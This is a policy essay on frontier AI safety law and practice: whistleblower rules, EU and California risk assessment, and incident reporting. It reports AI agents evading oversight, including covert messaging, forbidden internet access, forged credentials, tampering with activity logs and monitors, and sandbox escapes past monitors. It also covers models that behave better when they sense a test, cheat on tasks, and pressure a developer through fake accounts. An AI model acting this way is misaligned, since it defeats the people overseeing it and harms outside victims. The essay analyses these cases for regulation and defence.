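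All employees can report breaches, and SB 53 gives them more breaches to report. But the law defines "covered employee" vaguely, so it is unclear who has the fuller protection. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the term might include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, or only a few members of the safety team. Nobody can calculate what share of the workforce has the fuller protection until a court or the legislature settles this.

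The limit on reporting dangers matters more because developers write their own frameworks. If a framework commits the company to a second trial, every employee can report that the company skipped it. Under a vaguer framework, skipping the trial may not be a violation, and an engineer who reports it may not be protected.

A coalition letter from Transparency International U.S. (2025) asks Congress to pass an AI Whistleblower Protection Act as a minimum on which states could build. It argues that such an act would not be enough without AI laws whose violations employees could report. In California, the pending bill AB 1 would strengthen existing protections.

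### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The best-known dispute over these questions began on 1 October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. A week later the researchers published a letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers.

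OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation, and Balesni also worked on the incident inside OpenAI.

*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports the three's separate accounts of their dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and called the firing "pretextual". According to their letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in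 dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the firings.

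The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggested. Wang confirms that the inbox was an issue, which fits OpenAI's statement that the case involved more than METR. Korbak and Balesni confirm that their contact with outsiders was at issue but deny that it was improper. Settling the dispute would require the messages and materials they shared, the policies in force at the time and any permission they had, none of which OpenAI has published. OpenAI's agreement with the letter's recommendations does not show why it dismissed the people who wrote it.

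### Whether the law would have protected them

California's law is the most relevant if the three worked under California employment contracts, which is not clear from the public accounts. All three worked on safety or alignment teams, and two had investigated a serious incident, so they had a reasonable claim to be covered employees. Identifying a protected report would be harder. METR is a private organisation, so telling it about a danger is not a report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The open letter came after the dismissals, so it could not have caused them.

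One of the researchers could qualify for protection if they had earlier warned a superior at OpenAI about a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. General calls for caution, or for giving evaluators more access, would probably not be specific enough. If the researcher had evidence that the warning contributed to the dismissal, they could make OpenAI prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Nobody has said publicly whether any of the researchers gave such a warning.

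The other laws would have helped even less. New York's law covers more kinds of danger, but it too protects only reports to superiors and public bodies, and no public account places the researchers in New York. The Illinois protections had not yet taken effect. The EU protections might apply to someone employed in Europe who had reported a breach to the AI Office, but none of the three has said they did.

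None of these laws protects an employee simply for speaking candidly to an outside evaluator, nor does SB 53 protect evaluators who raise concerns. Companies have sound reasons to control what information they share, since an evaluator may work with several competitors and a careless message could expose security weaknesses. But an evaluator learns little if its main contact fears being fired for answering a question too fully. A developer could reduce that risk by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what its contact person may share and who decides in doubtful cases. The executive responsible for the risk under investigation should not make that decision.

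## Assessing and monitoring risk before and after release

Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must do a full risk assessment of a model with systemic risk before it goes on the market, and repeat the assessment if something undermines its result. Between full assessments, they run quicker tests and monitor how people use the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter set a minimum standard far beyond industry practice. California also requires developers to report on catastrophic risks from models that their own staff use.

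### From a list of risks to a decision

A developer first lists the four risks that the Code specifies and any others its model could cause. The factors to consider, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, include how fast a harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it grows with the model's abilities or number of users.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios. One for biological weapons might involve a biology graduate with no experience of virology who spends several months using the model to plan how to make a virus. Testers must be able to get at least as much out of the model as the people in the scenario could, so if the graduate could fine-tune the model or connect it to the web, the testers have to do the same.

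Some of the evidence comes from outside the model, such as incident records, expert interviews and the abilities of competitors' models. The rest comes from tests, which must be reproducible by others and fairly indicate how the model behaves outside the test setting. Testers need a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most kinds of test.

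The developer then estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. Take the company that tested whether its model helps people plan the production of a virus. Suppose it believes that 20 people a year might try to misuse the model, that the model adds 10 percentage points to their chance of a workable plan, and that 1% of workable plans lead to an attack:

20 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.02 extra attacks a year, or one every 50 years

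Nobody knows the last of these inputs well. If it were 10%, the estimate would be one attack every five years, and if it were 0.1%, one every 500 years. The Code also accepts ratings in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", but "moderate" could cover the same hundredfold range, so the developer should record the assumptions behind the rating.

Next, the developer compares the result with the acceptance criteria in its framework, adding a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that missed some of its abilities, and safeguards that might be bypassed. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer may have to withhold the model, restrict access or recall a version already on the market while it adds safeguards and repeats the steps.

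### The model report

The developer explains its decision to the AI Office in a model report, due by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The company in the example might write that its reasoning holds only while the model cannot browse the web. A condition this specific commits the company to reopening the assessment if the model gains web access, and an official can check whether it did.

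The report includes all test results relevant to the risks, how the developer ran and scored the tests, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. It contains at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents the developer from picking the most reassuring samples. The report also describes how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

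Developers can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. They publish a summary, without sensitive details, if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Google's public *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers many of the same subjects, including outside testing and monitoring after launch. Its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a separate heading for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

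### What triggers a new assessment

A developer must redo the full assessment and update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. The Code's examples include:

- a condition that the report itself named has come about;
- the model has gained abilities, tools or more computing power for each answer;
- people are using the model in materially different ways;
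- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- better test methods have appeared, or new findings suggest that the old tests were misleading.

If the developer is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the assessment and the report before the change reaches the market. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Developers also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing about the model has changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

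The developer doesn't have to repeat work that is still valid. The quick tests between full assessments need not meet the Code's standards for rigour. The developer can also do less for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older model that has either passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios or score meaningfully higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know the older model well. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify. The developer could then skip outside evaluators, six-monthly updates and a public summary. If the older model later proves unsafe, the developer has six months to find another suitable model for comparison or do the work it skipped.

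### A model that gains tools

Suppose the company with the biology trial releases its model on 1 March 2027 and plans to add web browsing and a tool for running code on 1 June. The model is already in the framework's tier for raising people's success rate by 15 percentage points. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so the company has set another at 30 points.

In April, the company runs its quick virology test on the version with tools, and the score rises from 61% to 74%. The new tools alone would justify a fresh assessment, and the higher score rules out the lighter route. The company must also reassess the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control, because a model that can browse and run code can do more in both areas. It may keep its earlier manipulation test results if the tools would not change them.

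The company repeats the human trial with the safeguards switched off. In the web-only group, 9 of 60 people succeed, compared with 21 of 60 in the group using the model and its tools. The measured effect is 20 percentage points, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 35, so the company treats the model as having reached the 30-point tier.

With the existing filters on, 15 of 60 people succeed, because the tools let them break a blocked question into searches that look harmless. The upper end of the interval is 24 points, well above the framework's 15-point limit for release. The company then lets only vetted researchers use the tools for biology questions and runs another trial. This time 10 of 60 people succeed, against 9 in the web-only group, and the upper end is 14.7 points. Outside testers find no reliable way around the new restriction, and the company launches the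 tools a month late.

| Date | Event | Requirement under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Model goes on the market | AI Office has the model report |
| April | Quick test shows a higher score | Full assessment, reusing only work that is still valid |
| May | Existing filters fail the trial | Tools stay off the market; more safeguards and another round |
| 28 June | Company confirms the updated report | Version number, date and changelog |
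| 1 July | Tools go live | Assessment and report already complete |
| 5 July | Five business days after confirmation | AI Office has the update |
| Early January 2028 | Six months later | Next regular update, if one is still due |

The AI Office may therefore receive the update after customers have the tools. The company can take up to 15 more business days, until 26 July, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.

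If a customer had connected similar tools to the model, the company could not have started its assessment until it found out, when people would already have been using them. California's SB 53 is less clear. It requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, and the company could argue that adding tools does not modify the model because its weights stay the same.

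### Monitoring after release

Developers need to learn how people use a model, what goes wrong and whether its abilities have changed. The Code gives examples of methods but does not require any particular one. A developer can analyse usage logs in ways that protect privacy, and look for accounts that repeatedly probe a forbidden subject. It can collect complaints from users, pay researchers who find flaws, and search malware, public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse. A developer that sells its own products built on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

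Some researchers need more access than customers get. Unless the model qualifies for the lighter route, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can also see any available chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. The developer may not punish evaluators who follow the rules, and may not delay publication by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases.

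Reviewing logs is difficult, and a search can miss incidents, as Anthropic found when it looked for cases in which its models had broken into outside computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

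The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that catches just under half of all incidents would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finding all four. Developers can test a search better by planting many artificial incidents of different kinds in the logs and counting how many it finds.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it gets no usage logs from people who run the model on their own computers. It also cannot close their accounts, update their filters or recall their copies. They can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards or combine it with tools the developer never tested. The developer can still follow public forums, test popular modified versions and collect researchers' reports, but it cannot see changes that people keep private.

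Publishing weights makes some checks easier. Researchers can examine the model without asking permission, and they may find problems that a small group of approved evaluators would miss. Their findings will help with the next model more than with copies already in circulation, so most of the protection has to come before release. The developer should fine-tune the model as an attacker would and test the result. It can also offer access through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights, which the Code lists as an example of a safeguard.

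### Models inside the company

A developer may use a model to write code and run experiments long before releasing it. The Code's test of acceptable risk applies at this stage too, but the first full assessment is not due until the model reaches the market, so it may get only quick tests for months. The model report must later describe how the company used the model internally, including any work on building, overseeing or testing other models.

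SB 53 requires large frontier developers to cover internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing. The statute does not specify how much evidence these confidential summaries must contain. A useful summary would identify the models in use, what they may do without human approval, how the company monitors them and what has changed since the last summary.

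These summaries have become more important as AI does more of the developers' own work. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (ifeng Tech, 2026) notes that OpenAI's agents had also tried to tamper with records of their activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

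Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that California still needs to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research. If that happened, a developer might use one model to build the next and never sell the first. A quarterly summary could easily arrive after the company had replaced the model it describes.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators could check how much of internal agents' activity a company monitors, especially when it involves model weights or training infrastructure. Evaluators could also test whether the monitoring software catches misuse and read a sample of the cases it flagged. The company could include the same information in its summaries to the state.

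### Whether tests measure real behaviour

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or deliberately hide an ability. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this awareness undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that it will become harder to detect as models get better at concealing it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published new evidence on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, ifeng Tech reports. The figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether it acted differently as a result.

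Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested can also miss cases where it recognizes a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes earlier AISI testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong writer peralice, reports a small experiment that tested the effect on behaviour more directly. Two Claude models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one rather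 obvious trap, and peralice describes it as very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a developer that tested Fable 5.2 only in settings with such a cue would understate its cheating about fivefold.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had reported a similar pattern a year earlier. His *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness that it was being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding that awareness reduced it.

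Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness with tools that read a model's internal states. By its measure, this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The objection seems right, because a regulator needs to know whether awareness made the model more cautious or more reckless, and by how much.

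The gap has already led to a disagreement over what the results mean. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. The improvement should carry over to customers if it came from training, but it might disappear in real use if it came from awareness of the test.

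Dismissing bad behaviour just because a model thought the setting was artificial would be a mistake. AISI's own researchers reran the incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model.

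Tests of ability have related problems. A model can score too high by cheating, and UK AISI describes its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. If the model in the biology trial recognised the exercise and held back by giving poorer advice, it would score too low and the company would underestimate the danger. The Code requires testers to minimise this risk, for example by fine-tuning the model or changing the prompts. The company could compare results with and without signs that the model is being tested, and add any difference to its safety margin.

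Monitoring after release can catch some of what tests miss, but it is weakening as well. AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are declining, some faster than AISI had expected.

In one of AISI's experiments, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

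Monitors that read a model's reasoning could miss more of its planning as models become able to do more without writing it down. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when harmful behaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. The Code gives a less readable chain of thought as an example of a change that developers should report to the AI Office.

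### Disclosing the choices behind a test

Test results also depend on developers' choices, including when to stop testing. Suppose a model with its safeguards on actually raises people's success rate by 15 points, the company's limit for release. A trial that uses the upper end of a 95% interval would let this model pass by luck about one time in 40. If the company ran the trial ten times, the chance of at least one pass would be about 22%. In the worked example, the company had a good reason to run another trial because it had changed the safeguards. If its report gave only the last result, the AI Office could not tell whether the company had retested for that reason or had repeated the trial until the model passed.

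In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Developers would place each of their decisions on the list and give the principles behind it. They could still choose as they liked, but the AI Office could compare their decisions and challenge any that were out of line with the rest.

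One of Martino Lena's examples is how OpenAI treated refusals when it tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities. OpenAI counted a refused task as a success, assuming that the model could have done it but would not. This makes OpenAI more likely to overestimate the danger than to miss it. Martino Lena finds the choice defensible, and OpenAI partly disclosed it, but did not present it in the document as a judgement about which error is worse. Another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for the same behaviour.

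There are good reasons to hesitate before requiring developers to disclose more about their testing. The Code already requires them to explain how they ran and scored their tests, and to keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. A further list of disclosures could produce pages of standard wording from lawyers and take time away from testing. Publishing what a company chose not to test might point attackers to the gaps, and detailed descriptions of tests could end up in training data and help later models recognise them. A developer that admitted stopping its tests early might also look worse than one that had never considered whether it had tested enough.

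These objections are stronger against a long public list than against a few confidential entries in the model report. Before testing starts, the AI Office could ask developers to write down how many trials they will run, when they will stop and how they will count refusals. Developers would then list every trial in the report and explain any departure from the plan. Medical researchers have long registered their trials in advance for much the same reason.

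*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) more narrowly proposes that developers regularly publish a few indicators of how well others can understand and evaluate a model's reasoning. Independent evaluators could track these indicators over time, and developers would have more reason to keep the reasoning readable. A few standard measures are easier to compare than dozens of written explanations, but they would not show whether a company had run the same trial ten times.

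## Reporting serious incidents

A developer that detects a serious event through its monitoring may have to report it to a government office within days. The laws differ on which events count. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a California official said the state's law did not require a report.

### Definitions and deadlines

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this into fixed deadlines that depend on the type of harm. The American laws each set one main deadline, and California and Illinois add a shorter one for emergencies.

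| Law | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the loss of model weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |
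| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state, whose new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
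| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable law enforcement or public safety authority |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
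- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, as Skadden explains, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which may be well before the developer is certain. Under the Code, the period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

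A Californian incident report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but does not have to.

The Code requires much more. The first report covers the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, evidence of the model's involvement, and the developer's response and recommendations to the authorities. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, including near misses.

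In California, the public can't obtain individual incident reports, because the statute exempts them from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office must also give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. The public can report incidents too, but the Office only has to review developers' reports.

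California's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the Office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's reporting rules. The federal rules must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. To use this option, a developer must declare that it will follow the federal rules. If it breaks them, it also violates California law and can still face state penalties. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer meet these conditions.

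This spares developers from reporting the same event twice, but a designated federal rule does not have to require them to send anything to California. The state could stop receiving reports directly and depend on a federal agency to pass them on.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents on separate tasks, and in many of these exercises the agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with each other. Some found a way to leave messages for other agents in shared internal software, and later to reach the internet through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May.

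On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared software and caused an outage. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, closed the weakness it knew about and later rebuilt the software, which also wiped the messages. The leaders responsible for this response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

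The incident involved a test made up of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI ran it on models with weaker safeguards than the versions its customers use, to measure the models' full ability. None of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for answers on other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

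About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents refused to take part. Others recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, one of them because another agent had told it to.

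Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. By then, the agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, it connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack. It then notified the company and disclosed its own part the next day.

There are no reports of injuries, and OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. The company did not run its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate after learning what to look for.

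### Why California's law did not require a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Two of the law's four categories require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines using a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models, but this did not meet the threshold because no one was injured.

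The fourth category, deception of the developer, does not require an injury. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too generous to the company. The statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well models could hack the software it gave them, and some of the earlier activity happened in training, outside any evaluation.

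The other two conditions are harder to judge. The agents used forged credentials to gain an administrator's powers, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's controls. A lawyer for the company could answer that the agents mostly exploited software weaknesses, and that bypassing a control is different from deceiving the people who run it. It also takes judgment to decide whether the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions that nobody directed. There was at least a reasonable argument for treating the incident as reportable.

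The developer first decides whether an event fits the definition. If it reads the fourth category narrowly and files nothing, the Office has no report to question. In this case, officials could form an opinion because OpenAI and Hugging Face had made the facts public.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that more work remained. By September he was calling it a mistake to have chosen the narrower law over his vetoed SB 1047, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (KTVU, 2026) reports that earlier that month he and state legislators Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. Such a pact would again be voluntary, but it could take effect sooner than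 an amendment.

OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's pending bill AB 1 would set reporting deadlines of one hour and 24 hours.

### The same facts under the other laws

Suppose the deadlines ran from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face.

| Law | Does the incident count? | Report due |
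|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July 2026 |
| California | No, according to the state, though the deception category is arguable | 4 August 2026, if it had counted |
| New York and Illinois, had their laws been in force | Probably not, if their definitions follow California's | 23 July 2026, if it had counted |

The EU Code fits these facts best because its five-day category applies to a breach even if no one is injured. The main doubt is whether the duty covered the research model that drove the attack, since OpenAI used it only internally. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, also reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Its role was smaller, but it still connects a commercial model to the breach. Even if a report was due on 25 July, the Commission could not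 have fined OpenAI at the time for missing the deadline, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

If New York and Illinois count only the same kinds of harm as reportable as California does, their shorter 72-hour deadline would have made no difference, because OpenAI would have had nothing to report.

The version that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, was broader. It covered a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and the critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face incident would have had a good chance of meeting that test. Governor Hochul objected that the bill lacked specificity. The phrase "behavior other than at the request of a user" could describe many trivial errors, but the requirement of demonstrable evidence would have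 excluded most of them.

OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before every date in the table, but a legal duty would still have affected what the company had to disclose later. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the attack and the test that led to it, but not the warning signs from May, which appeared in the August report. The Code would have required updates and a root cause analysis, while California would not have required OpenAI to add to an incomplete first report.

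### From the first alert to the final report

A developer needs an incident procedure before an incident happens, because the shortest reporting deadlines leave no time to work out who should do what. OpenAI's experience illustrates most of the steps.

The developer first has to detect the event and tell someone who can act. OpenAI had useful information in late May, but it did not reach the people who handled the July outage. Such a gap could also be a legal problem under a rule like that of Illinois. If one team knows enough to form a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred, a regulator may argue that the company knew, and that the 72 hours started then. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't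 confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Next, the developer should classify the event under each law separately, since a cyberattack that injures no one may be reportable within five days under EU law but not reportable at all under California law. The developer should write down its reasons, especially when it decides not to report. An invented entry for a minor event might read: "A test agent opened a file outside its folder. We had granted the permission by mistake. The event affected no outside system and injured no one, and there was no attempt to hide the action. It is not reportable. We will reopen the case if the logs show otherwise." An entry like this helps auditors check the decision and helps colleagues see which new facts would change it.

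Classification should not delay efforts to stop the harm, but the developer has to **preserve the evidence** while it makes repairs. When OpenAI rebuilt its shared software in July, the rebuild wiped the agents' messages. The company was later able to reconstruct much of what happened, but copying everything first would have been safer. A developer should keep the logs, the models' written reasoning, the exact version of the model and its settings, and the messages between staff. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, which keeps it available for study but out of use. In early August, 15 state attorneys general ordered the company to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

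Then the developer must **notify** the authorities, even if it still knows little. In its first report, it should separate what it has confirmed from what it suspects, and say when it will send more information. Victims also need to know, although SB 53 does not require the developer to tell them. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion when OpenAI contacted it, but other account owners may not have known that agents had used their accounts.

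**Following up** takes longer than the first report and often changes what is known about the incident. A week after its first statement, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services in the incident. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its account of what the agents did, while METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. Outside investigations take time, so a developer should send its first report to the regulator without waiting for one.

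Finally, the developer has to correct the causes. OpenAI paused part of its training and tightened the isolation of its test systems. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. The final report should let a regulator match each cause with a change and see how the developer will test whether that change works.

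### Near misses

The Hugging Face incident was the largest of several such cases to become public. The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in that incident, OpenAI announced that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted on the software platform GitHub. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. None of these events is known to have injured anyone, so SB 53 would not have required reports of them unless they fell into the deception category.

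Reports of near misses are useful because they can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone. The aviation industry learned this from a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

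The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lessons. NASA has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

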